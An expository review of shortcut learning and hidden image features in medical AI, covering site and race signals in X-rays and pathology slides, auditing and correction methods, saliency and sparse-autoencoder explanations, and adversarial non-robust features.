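Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which participants avoided refried beans or beer, something a knee X-ray should not be able to show. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the American research project that also supplied those for the knee-pain study. Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, reports that the team used more than 25,000 X-rays from 4,789 people, and that the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

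The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, attempts to remove the influence of equipment and site were only marginally successful because the models picked up other patterns instead, a problem Hill called "pernicious".

Some of the signal that predicted beer drinking may have come from the patients rather than the equipment. Networks can infer sex from many kinds of image, and men and women differ in how much beer they drink. This would still be a shortcut, because the network would be detecting the patient's sex and not an effect of drinking on the knee.

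The result raises doubts about the knee-pain score, which came from the same images. When tested at sites left out of training, that score had kept most of its power to explain the racial gap in pain, so traces of the site cannot account for most of that power. The test doesn't rule out a shortcut common to all five sites, but the beer experiment doesn't show that the pain network used one. Hill's team wrote, in a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, that a model's ability to learn such variables "merely establishes potential" for it to use them in another task.

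### Hospital signatures in cancer slides

Like the metal token, differences in slide preparation can reveal which hospital an image came from. Laboratories differ in how they preserve tissue, how long they leave it in each stain and which scanner they use. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of slides from many hospitals that researchers often use to train models. Across more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, networks identified the contributing hospital with average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998. The average AUC remained above 0.85 for every cancer even after standard methods were used to even out the stain colours.

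The networks could also have identified hospitals by differences between their patients, but Howard and colleagues concluded that laboratory differences mattered more. A model that used clinical characteristics instead of images identified the hospital with an average AUC of only 0.623. The team also took slides from a single hospital and altered the colours of a chosen group. When they altered every slide in the group, a network identified the group perfectly, and converting the images to greyscale reduced its AUC only to 0.934.

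Howard's team then tested which kinds of published prediction depended on these signatures. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others, so each hospital's slides usually end up in both the training and test sets. Howard's team kept all the slides from a hospital in the same part, and used an optimisation method to spread the outcome as evenly as possible across the parts.

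Of 56 characteristics that the networks could predict in the ordinary test, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the level of guessing, and the AUC for predicting whether squamous lung cancer would progress within three years fell from 0.589 to 0.485. Several mutations that had seemed visible in the tissue could also no longer be detected, although some were so rare that chance may have played a part.

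Other predictions were little affected, particularly those with a known basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade and oestrogen and progesterone receptor status in breast cancer. The receptor findings agree with the external results described earlier. Predictions of some features that pathologists cannot read off a slide, such as mutations in the gene TP53, also held up. The method therefore separates unknown features that depend on the hospital from those that do not, without anyone having to identify them.

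A network trained on a medical task may still learn features that reveal which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from the same collection. Features from the network trained on images of everyday objects identified the hospital with 70% accuracy, while features from the network trained on these slides to classify cancers did so with over 86% accuracy.

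### Race: a reproducible feature that experts cannot see

Radiologists generally believed that they could not identify a patient's race from a medical image, and that race therefore did not affect how they read images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify it very accurately. They used self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. On three large collections of chest X-rays, networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still reached 0.96 to 0.98. Networks also identified race from chest CT scans (0.87 on one outside dataset and 0.90 on another), mammograms (0.81), and X-rays of the neck and hand.

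The researchers tried to explain the networks' ability to predict race by known differences between groups. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54 and the diagnoses recorded for each X-ray with at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The networks were just as accurate for patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Some studies have found higher average bone density in Black Americans, so the team clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears, and the AUC stayed at 0.94 to 0.96. They could not confirm that clipping had removed all traces of bone. However, training on a dataset in which the racial groups had equal rates of disease gave an AUC of only 0.75, which is less consistent with the other results.

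The team next degraded the images to find where the information was:

- **Removing fine detail.** A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and blurs out texture. Accuracy dropped substantially only when the filter was so strong that the image was badly degraded to the eye.
- **Removing broad shapes.** A high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks remained accurate on images in which the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.
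- **Lowering the resolution.** The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and the result was better than chance even at 4 by 4.
- **Adding noise or blur.** This did more damage, reducing the AUC to 0.74–0.80 with noise and 0.64–0.72 with blur.
- **Covering parts of the image.** Removing any one of nine squares made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the full image. Covering the regions that saliency maps had marked as important still left an AUC of at least 0.67.

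Differences in equipment did not fully explain the result either, because it held for images from a single hospital or a single type of machine. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible for it.

Evidence from other images is mixed. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to rely on known confounders. Gichoya's team acknowledged an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which the AUC was only 0.66. They suspected this was because of how that study had reused a network trained on other datasets, but could not check. The ultrasound results do not refute the X-ray results, since the two kinds of image may contain different information.

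A network's ability to recognise race from images passes many of the tests a cautious doctor might set for an unknown feature. It is accurate, it transfers to new hospitals, and it persists when image quality is poor and after adjustment for the obvious confounders. It could still mislead a treatment decision. If doctors have tended to underdiagnose a disease in Black patients, a network trained on their diagnoses could use the racial signal to do the same. A test at another hospital where doctors underdiagnose in the same way would count the network's errors as correct.

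Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to recognise race, which shows that the images contain this information, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia relies on it. They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments do not establish this. The concern comes from combining their result with earlier studies in which diagnostic models performed worse for some racial groups.

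### How researchers look for shortcuts

Auditors usually start by testing the model at new sites, because this doesn't require guessing what the shortcut is. When no outside data exist, a useful substitute is to keep all of a hospital's images in either the training set or the test set, as Howard's team did. Both methods miss shortcuts that are the same everywhere, such as drains, so auditors also test for specific shortcuts they suspect.

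One way to check for a shortcut is to compare patients matched on the suspected confounder. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why models for collapsed lung performed differently in men and women. The models consistently gave the diagnosis a higher score when a chest drain was present, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. The researchers therefore compared accuracy in men and women in the ordinary test data and again in a version where the same proportion of each sex had drains. If a gap in accuracy closes when the drains are balanced, the drains are the more likely cause. This comparison requires someone to record which images contain a drain.

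Researchers can also plant a shortcut deliberately to test whether a method detects it. Boland and colleagues added artificial cues to medical images, including noise across the whole image and marks in one place. They then attached probes to the network's inner layers. These are small classifiers that try to make the final diagnosis from the information available at each layer. Networks trained on the altered images became confident too early or too strongly, with noise-like cues spread across the image affecting earlier layers and local marks affecting later ones.

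Pedersen and colleagues tried this on real shortcuts, attaching 17 probes to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and written reports. The curves for images with and without a drain separated only in the late layers, as they had for the planted marks. The study also shows how fragile an audit can be. A program had labelled the drains in images of patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five of these images, they found drains that the program had missed in three. The final AUC was almost the same with drains (0.840) as without (0.812), but this comparison can hide the shortcut, because when everyone in a group has a drain, the drain cannot help to separate sick from healthy patients.

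Probes can also look for hospital or demographic information, but finding it is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because a network may carry information that it does not use for the diagnosis. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, address this by comparing three networks. The first is the model under audit, the second predicts the same disease but is trained on data balanced by, for example, sex, and the third predicts sex. Software divides the images into regions and ranks them across the whole test set by their influence on each network's output. The audited model is probably using features related to sex if its ranking is more similar to the sex network's than the balanced model's ranking is.

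The method worked on chest X-rays and brain scans, and its scores rose as the team strengthened the link between sex and disease in the training data. It can locate a shortcut that no human can see, so it is well suited to unknown features. But the evidence is a correlation between rankings, and the auditor must think to test for sex and have each patient's sex on record.

### How well correction works

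The simplest correction is to rebalance the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the outcome, as in the middle row of the pneumonia table. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared this with methods that change the training itself. In one family of methods, the network splits its internal description of the image into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and training minimises

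L + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where L is the average error in predicting the disease and the confounder, D measures how far the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily that dependence counts. The aim is to leave nothing in z₁ that reveals the confounder. Their tests included chest X-rays with sex as the confounder and eye scans with an artificial one. The best models combined rebalancing with a method of this kind.

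Such methods need a label for the confounder, and they can remove real information when the confounder and the disease share a biological cause. Boland and colleagues reduced the need for labels by training a "teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then learned from the large, flawed dataset while also matching the teacher's predictions at each layer. In many cases the student did about as well as a model trained on clean data, even on images from elsewhere. However, the team had planted most of these shortcuts and so knew which images were clean, which is hard to determine when the feature is unknown.

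The problem is larger for pathology foundation models, which are big networks trained on huge numbers of slides and used by other developers as the first stage of their own models. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents tools for finding shortcuts in such networks, points out that a shortcut in the shared stage can pass to many later uses. De Jong and colleagues tested ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). Their "robustness index" is based on which patches of tissue a model places close together. It is the ratio of how often neighbours share a tissue type but come from different hospitals to how often they share a hospital but differ in tissue type. A value above 1 means that the model groups patches more by biology than by hospital.

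All ten models strongly encoded the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate slides, reports that only one of them, Virchow2, had a robustness index above 1, and that for nine of the ten, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93–99% accuracy. Errors in classifying cancers were also linked to the hospital, as the models confused tumours with other kinds of tissue from the same hospital. The benchmark also describes a later study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, which was a little more encouraging because models trained on more data tended to be more robust. But none was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the models' vectors did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

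*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) further trains ten models to make them more robust and evaluates them on tissue from 34 hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) looks at individual cases instead of averages and finds that, in every model tested, the hospital has more influence than the biology in some cases. A good average score can therefore hide a group of patients for whom the model is unreliable.

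These benchmarks mostly test classification of tissue or cancer type in small patches, whereas a treatment decision depends on a score for the whole slide. *HERO* (2026) notes that robustness has yet to be tested at that level on real prognostic and predictive tasks at several institutions. The hormone-therapy test also begins by turning patches into vectors without labels, so traces of the laboratory could enter its score in the same way. Tissue classification results cannot show whether this happens or whether it changes the treatment recommendation.

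### What a clean audit proves

If a well-designed audit finds nothing, the model probably does not rely much on the shortcuts that the auditors tested for, but it may still rely on shortcuts that nobody suspected. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* built detectors for specific shortcuts and applied them to four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In one, called COVIDx, differences in sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images. The other three had no such differences. This rules out the shortcuts that the detectors could find, but those collections could still contain others, such as a difference in how patients were positioned.

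Hospital records also limit the search. Auditors usually compare groups by sex, age, race or scanner because those categories are on file. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these comparisons miss faults caused by properties of the image signal that clinical logs don't record. The reversed colours at Mount Sinai were obvious once someone looked, but no one had listed them as a variable. Some newer methods do without recorded categories and search for groups of images with unusually many errors. However, they depend on the network's own representation of the images and may miss a group that it does not separate from the others.

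A failed audit can mislead too. Keeping hospitals apart may remove a genuine biological association that occurs mainly in one hospital's patients, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. A drop in accuracy at a new site can also come from differences in patients or labels. When the feature is unknown, nobody can examine it to tell whether it is a real but local signal or an artefact.

Howard's team recommends that developers report how the outcome varies between the hospitals in their data and, if it does vary, never train and test a model on patients from the same hospital. They also advise that a model may need a prospective test at an individual institution before doctors there use it, even if it has passed an external test.

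## Experiments that try to identify the feature

An audit can rule out particular shortcuts, but it does not identify the feature the model is responding to. If researchers could identify that feature, a pathologist could look for it on a patient's slide, and other groups could test whether it matters without using the network. Some methods show only where in the image the feature lies, while others have produced a description that people can learn to apply.

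### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient of the network's output, which for each pixel is how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. According to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, many later methods combine gradients with "activations", the numbers that a network's inner layers produce for a given image. In Grad-CAM, a widely used method of this kind, the map is

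M = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Each Aₖ is a coarse grid of activations that shows how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. The weight wₖ is the average gradient of the output with respect to the grid's values. M is large where patterns that raise the output are strongly present. Another method, occlusion, covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared the maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group did the same to show how far experts disagree. The team measured how much each map overlapped with the first outlines and how often its brightest point fell inside them.

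Grad-CAM generally came closest, but on average it was about a quarter worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on the brightest point. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, though for two findings its overlap was better than the radiologists'. The maps could be poor even when the networks predicted well. For example, the networks detected medical devices such as tubes with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide.

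Saporta and colleagues could not separate two possible causes of a poor match between the map and the area radiologists marked. The network may be using something irrelevant, in which case the map is a useful warning. Or the network may be using the right region and the map may be wrong, which could lead someone to reject a good model. Unknown features add a third possible cause, because a network that uses a real sign of disease outside the area radiologists normally mark would also score badly.

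Researchers can test a saliency map against the network itself instead of relying on clinicians' markings. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that each map ranked highest and measured how well the network's prediction was preserved as it kept more of the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this test, below the 0.683 for randomly selected pixels, and the best method scored 0.735. But the results conflicted with another test of the same maps and with how informative the maps looked, so the researchers advised using this measure with caution.

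Even a perfect map would show only a location, not which of the things visible there mattered. Some features, such as a photograph's lighting, have no particular location.

### Clustering and the discovery of a feature in colorectal cancer

The best example of researchers identifying an unknown feature comes from bowel cancer. Only a small subset of patients benefit from chemotherapy after surgery for stage II disease, and doctors have trouble telling which patients these are. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a network on 3,652 stage II and III cases to predict death from the cancer. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 on 1,239 other patients from the same period and 0.69 on 738 later ones. All the slides came from the Medical University of Graz in Austria, so neither test was an external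 validation.

The team first checked whether the network's scores merely reflected features that doctors already record. Nine known features, including the tumour's grade and how deeply it had grown, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers then sorted patches of tissue into 200 clusters, using a second network that places similar-looking patches close together. For each patient, they calculated how much of the tumour belonged to each cluster and used those amounts to predict the first network's score.

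| Features used to predict the network's score | Variation explained, first test group | Variation explained, later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nine known clinical and pathological features | 18% | 18% |
| Ten selected clusters | 57% | 61% |
| All 200 clusters | 73% | 80% |

These figures show how closely the clusters track the score. They do not prove that the network uses the same patterns, because it could use something that usually occurs alongside them. Between 20% and 27% of the variation remained unexplained.

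Three pathologists examined and described typical patches from the ten selected clusters. Most descriptions used familiar terms, such as low-grade tumour that still formed tubes, or small groups of high-grade cells surrounded by scar-like tissue. One cluster consisted of out-of-focus patches, mostly of low-grade tumour, and the network gave these patches low risk scores. The scores may have been low because the tumour was low-grade. But if the blur itself lowered them, the network was using a shortcut, and the pathologists' description would have helped to expose it.

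Another cluster had by far the highest average risk score, 2.76. The next-highest cluster averaged 0.97, and patches with cancer invading blood or lymph vessels, an established danger sign, averaged 1.03. The high-scoring patches showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells right next to fat, and the team named this the "tumor adipose feature". The amount of this feature in a patient's slides, measured by software, predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with the network's 0.68.

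A bowel tumour touching fat has probably grown through the bowel wall, which doctors already record as part of the cancer's stage. But the feature still predicted survival among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category. People could also recognise the feature, with two pathologists and three people without that training each judging 200 patches at accuracies from 87% to 95.5%.

Scoring a whole patient for the feature is harder than recognising it in a small patch. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the harder task at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example images, practised on other cases, and then scored slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope without knowing the outcomes. They classed the feature as absent, present in one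 place, present in several places, or widespread. They agreed on 72% of patients across the four classes and on 90% when deciding only whether the feature was widespread (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For invasion of lymph and blood vessels, which pathologists routinely report, L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 on the ordinary stain.

The feature was associated with worse survival, but this evidence was less clear. The team had planned to count the feature as present if it appeared in several places or was widespread. By that definition, patients with it were more likely to die of any cause (hazard ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For death from the cancer itself, which occurred in only 36 patients, the hazard ratio was 1.86, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so the result was compatible with no effect.

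L'Imperio and colleagues describe the relationship as "quantity-dependent", but their results look more like a threshold. Compared with patients who had none of the feature, the hazard ratio for death was 0.91 when it appeared in one place, 1.00 when it appeared in several and 1.87 when it was widespread. The middle groups had too few patients to determine the shape of the relationship.

Independent work by pathologists makes the feature more credible. Under the microscope, they had described tumours whose cells touch fat cells with no connective tissue between them, a sign called SARIFA. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compared SARIFA with the network's feature and found them strikingly similar. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups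 and found that tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among those whom a deep-learning model had classed as high-risk. This result is hard to explain by the staining or scanners of a single hospital.

Now that the feature has a name, a pathologist can check it or disagree about it, and researchers can more easily study whether chemotherapy helps patients with the feature more than others. But it remains a prognostic marker. Neither the Graz nor the Monza study tested whether it predicts benefit from chemotherapy, and all the studies in a meta-analysis of the human-observed sign, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, were retrospective.

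### Generated images that change the prediction

Clustering finds patterns that correlate with a score. To find out what a model actually uses, researchers can change an image and see whether the output changes. The earlier COVID-19 audit did this by moving markers by hand. For features that are harder to cut and paste, researchers can train a second network to produce "counterfactual" images, which are realistic altered versions of an image that receive a different prediction.

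*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to five programs, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. For each program, the team trained generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one the program rated benign and one it rated malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not move the program's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, and recorded every difference they noticed.

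All five programs used some signs that dermatologists use. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every program and nearly always made a program more likely to predict melanoma. Several programs also responded to irregular pigment networks, the number of colours in the lesion or a blue-white veil over it.

But the programs also responded to things outside the lesion, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole picture. The direction of these effects often differed between programs. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist on the team, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that many melanomas in a training set might, by chance, have been on hairy skin.

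A generator may change several things at once, so a difference between two generated images does not prove that this particular difference mattered. The team tested colour directly by using software to shift the colour of 20,260 images while leaving everything else unchanged. A pinker tint made the program DeepDerm rate lesions as more benign and the app Scanoma rate them as more malignant, matching the pattern in the generated images. Lighting and camera settings can produce the same tint, so they could change a patient's result.

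Identifying a feature did not always show whether it was a shortcut. Brown spots on the surrounding skin influenced several programs. Established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma do not include these spots, but they can reflect years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor. Whether a program should use them depends on whether it is meant to judge the lesion or the patient's overall risk.

The method also relies on experts noticing the difference between the paired images. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the dermatologists might miss a subtle change that strongly affects a program. A truly unknown feature could be such a change. The pairs might still help, because people can learn a pattern from enough examples before they have a word for it.

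### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to untangle the mixed meanings in a foundation model's vectors. It rewrites each vector as a short list of active features chosen from a much larger set. *SCALE* (2026), a method for producing counterfactual explanations of whole slides, gives a typical design. It starts with a vector x of 1,536 numbers for each patch and calculates

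z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here z has 12,288 numbers, one for each possible feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild the original vector from them. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise the average over patches of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises the total activity in z, so the network learns to describe each patch with only a few active features. Researchers can then look at the patches that activate a feature most and try to name what they share.

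A sparse autoencoder can describe a patch as a combination of features, such as high-grade tumour, fat and blur, whereas clustering assigns each patch to one group. The autoencoder also works on the model's own vectors instead of those from a separate network.

Splitting vectors into cleaner parts has given promising results recently. Vilars and colleagues used this general approach to get the groups of features that they matched to gene activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found that just ten sparse features could retain up to 87.8% of the full vectors' performance on later tasks. They used a large language model to put the features into words. Each description is a hypothesis that someone still has to check on new images, as the pathologists did for the tumour-fat feature.

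A more basic problem is that the list of features may not be unique. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, a result cited in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026). If a second training run divides the same vectors differently, a named feature may partly reflect the run that produced it. A feature that appears in several runs, and in models trained on other slides, is more likely to reflect something real in the tissue.

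Finding a feature in a foundation model also does not show that a particular treatment score depends on it. This would be fairly easy to check in the early design of the prostate test, which averages the vectors of all the patches. The equation for x̂ only multiplies and adds, so the average of the rebuilt vectors is W₂z̄ + b₂, where z̄ is the average amount of each feature on the slide. Researchers could set one feature to zero, recalculate the score and see whether a man's result changed from positive to negative. They would need access to the company's network, and none of these projects tried this experiment on the hormone-therapy test.

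### Linking the prostate score to tumour biology

Researchers can also study how the tumours of patients with high scores differ biologically, without trying to describe the visible pattern. Shetty, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with Artera's prognostic score in *Opening the Black Box*. They analysed DNA from 181 men with oligometastatic prostate cancer, which has spread to only a few places, and gene activity in 107.

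Higher scores were associated with extra copies of MYC, a gene that drives cell growth. In *Interpreting the Model*, Sutera, Shetty and colleagues report extra copies in 48% of men with higher scores and 25% of those with lower ones. About half the men with higher scores did not have the extra copies, so the score cannot simply be a measure of them. Higher scores were also associated with differences in the activity of about 1,000 genes. Some of these genes control cell division and DNA repair. Others take part in remodelling the tissue around the tumour, or in epithelial-mesenchymal transition, in which cancer cells attach less tightly to their neighbours and become more mobile.

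The team also tried to locate the biology on the slide by placing heat maps of the network's attention over measurements of gene activity at thousands of spots on the same tissue. In UroToday's *Study Explores Biologic Pathways Underlying AI-Based Biomarker in Oligometastatic Prostate Cancer* (2026), Shetty said that image quality had reduced this part of the study from six patients to four. The regions with the most attention contained cancerous gland cells with high MYC activity in some patients, but were in the connective tissue around those cells in others.

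Sutera and colleagues also report that specialist pathologists could not distinguish high-attention from low-attention regions by their appearance, and could not identify the feature even though they had its location.

Shetty and colleagues concluded that the AI "is reading real tumor biology rather than spurious signals". The AI is plausibly reading tumour biology, but the evidence does not rule out that it is also reading spurious signals. Suppose that a score is the sum of two unrelated parts that vary equally, one reflecting tumour growth and the other reflecting which laboratory stained the slide. The score's correlation with tumour growth would be 0.71, which a study of 100 patients would easily detect, although half the variation in the score came from the laboratory. A correlation with biology therefore shows that the score contains some biological information, but not how much of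 the score comes from something else.

The men in this study included participants in several trials, so differences between laboratories are a realistic concern. The team could test for them by checking whether the score tracks MYC equally well in each trial, and whether men with similar tumours score differently in different trials.

The score also includes clinical values such as tumour stage. More advanced tumours tend to have both a higher stage and more active growth genes, so the score might correlate with MYC even if its image features added nothing. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by comparing the test's image features with measurements of proteins in single cells. It would also be useful to compare men with the same stage and Gleason score. Any accurate measure of how aggressive a cancer is, including a pathologist's grade, should correlate with genes for cell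 growth, so a correlation alone doesn't show that the image adds to the measures doctors already have.

The result most relevant to hormone therapy is that genes that respond to male hormones were less active in the high-attention regions with many dividing cancer cells. A tumour that depends less on these hormones might gain less from ADT. But the result comes from a few men, and the study did not compare men who received ADT with men who did not, so this is only a hypothesis to test in the separate hormone-therapy model.

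### The dispute over post hoc explanations

All these methods are "post hoc": researchers apply them to a finished model that was not designed to be explained. Some critics think such explanations do more harm than good. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. With a heat map, the clinician has to guess what mattered in the marked region, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The paper recommended relying on thorough validation instead.

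Babic and colleagues made a related argument, summarised by HealthExec, that an explanation produced afterwards gives a false impression of understanding the model, which they called "ersatz understanding". They added that changing a few pixels can produce a contradictory result, and that such explanations do little to make anyone accountable.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what the model does, but argue that an approximation can still improve users' "functional understanding", help clinicians and AI reach more accurate decisions together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. They do not regard explanations as a complete solution. Experiments can test whether explanations make clinicians more accurate, but whether patients are owed an explanation is an ethical question.

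Much of the disagreement depends on how good the approximation is and what it is used for. In the colorectal study, the 200 clusters accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in the network's scores, which leaves a typical error about half as large as the normal spread of scores between patients. For a patient near a treatment cut-off, the explanation could easily indicate low risk when the network's score was high. A doctor who used it to justify that patient's chemotherapy might be giving a reason that had nothing to do with the score. The critics are right about this use, and the prostate findings are weaker still, because they do not explain any individual man's score.

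The same approximation was good enough to suggest that tumour cells next to fat might indicate a worse prognosis. Pathologists in Monza could then test that idea on their own patients with a microscope. Their result would still hold even if the Graz network had been using a different feature.

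## Theory: what an accurate prediction does and does not establish

Pathologists learned to recognise the tumour-fat feature after researchers showed it to them, but specialists could not tell what set the high-attention regions of prostate slides apart. Such a failure could mean that the network has picked up something meaningless, or that the images contain a real pattern that people cannot see or have no word for. Even a real and accurate signal can lead doctors to treat the wrong patients, because predicting an outcome is different from knowing how a treatment would affect it.

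### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Computer scientists call these altered images adversarial examples. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a panda that a network labelled as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after such a change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these changes affect patterns that really help to identify objects. Many had assumed that the changes worked because networks had learned accidental quirks of their training images.

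They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when

E[y f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. In other words, the feature's value tends to have the same sign as the correct label. The feature is also robust if

E[min y f(x + δ)] > 0

where the minimum is taken over all small changes δ, so that each image gets the most damaging one. A useful but "non-robust" feature passes the first condition and fails the second.

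To test whether such features exist, the team trained a network on ordinary photographs. They then chose a new label for each photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, altered the pixels slightly until the network gave that label, and stored the altered picture under the new label. To a person, the collection looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The team trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were only noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

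| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible features there lead to the wrong answer, whereas with random labels a little information from those features may leak into the new labels. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test "cats", so its correct answers must come from something other than the visible features.

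The computer scientist Eric Wallace objected that the second network was just copying knowledge from the first, which had been trained on correct labels. According to Buckner, Ilyas's team conceded this but replied that only non-robust features could have transferred the knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained by self-supervised methods, and concluded that these features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. The first stage of the hormone-therapy test used self-supervised training, so findings about networks trained with labels may not apply to it. Ilyas's team had also acknowledged that some adversarial examples might not exploit non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes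 these from the ones that do.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same design to five collections of biomedical images. To a radiologist, the altered images would look unchanged but mislabelled. As the title indicates, the phenomenon occurs in biomedical images as well as in photographs of animals and objects.

These experiments show that a pattern can be invisible to people and still carry information. A clinician's failure to see a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is meaningless. But the test images in the original experiment came from the same collections as the training images, so a trace of how someone collected the photographs could also have worked on the test images. The experiments also provide little evidence about how common such features are in treatment scores.

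Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A heat map or a description in familiar terms would leave out part of what drives the prediction.

### Artefacts and missing concepts

Buckner argues that a pattern can be signal, noise or an artefact, and that the debate has wrongly considered only the first two. Buckner defines an artefact as a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. This definition covers more than the traces of staining and scanning that audits look for, because a network's own calculations could also produce artefacts.

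Artefacts can be informative. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source was, although there was no streak of light in the scene. Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. When software approximates a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the approximation overshoots at the jump. In a recording of the heart's electrical activity, the overshoot could help to separate the phases of the heartbeat, but an engineer who read the heart's voltage from it to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. People need to know where an artefact comes from to tell which uses of it are safe.

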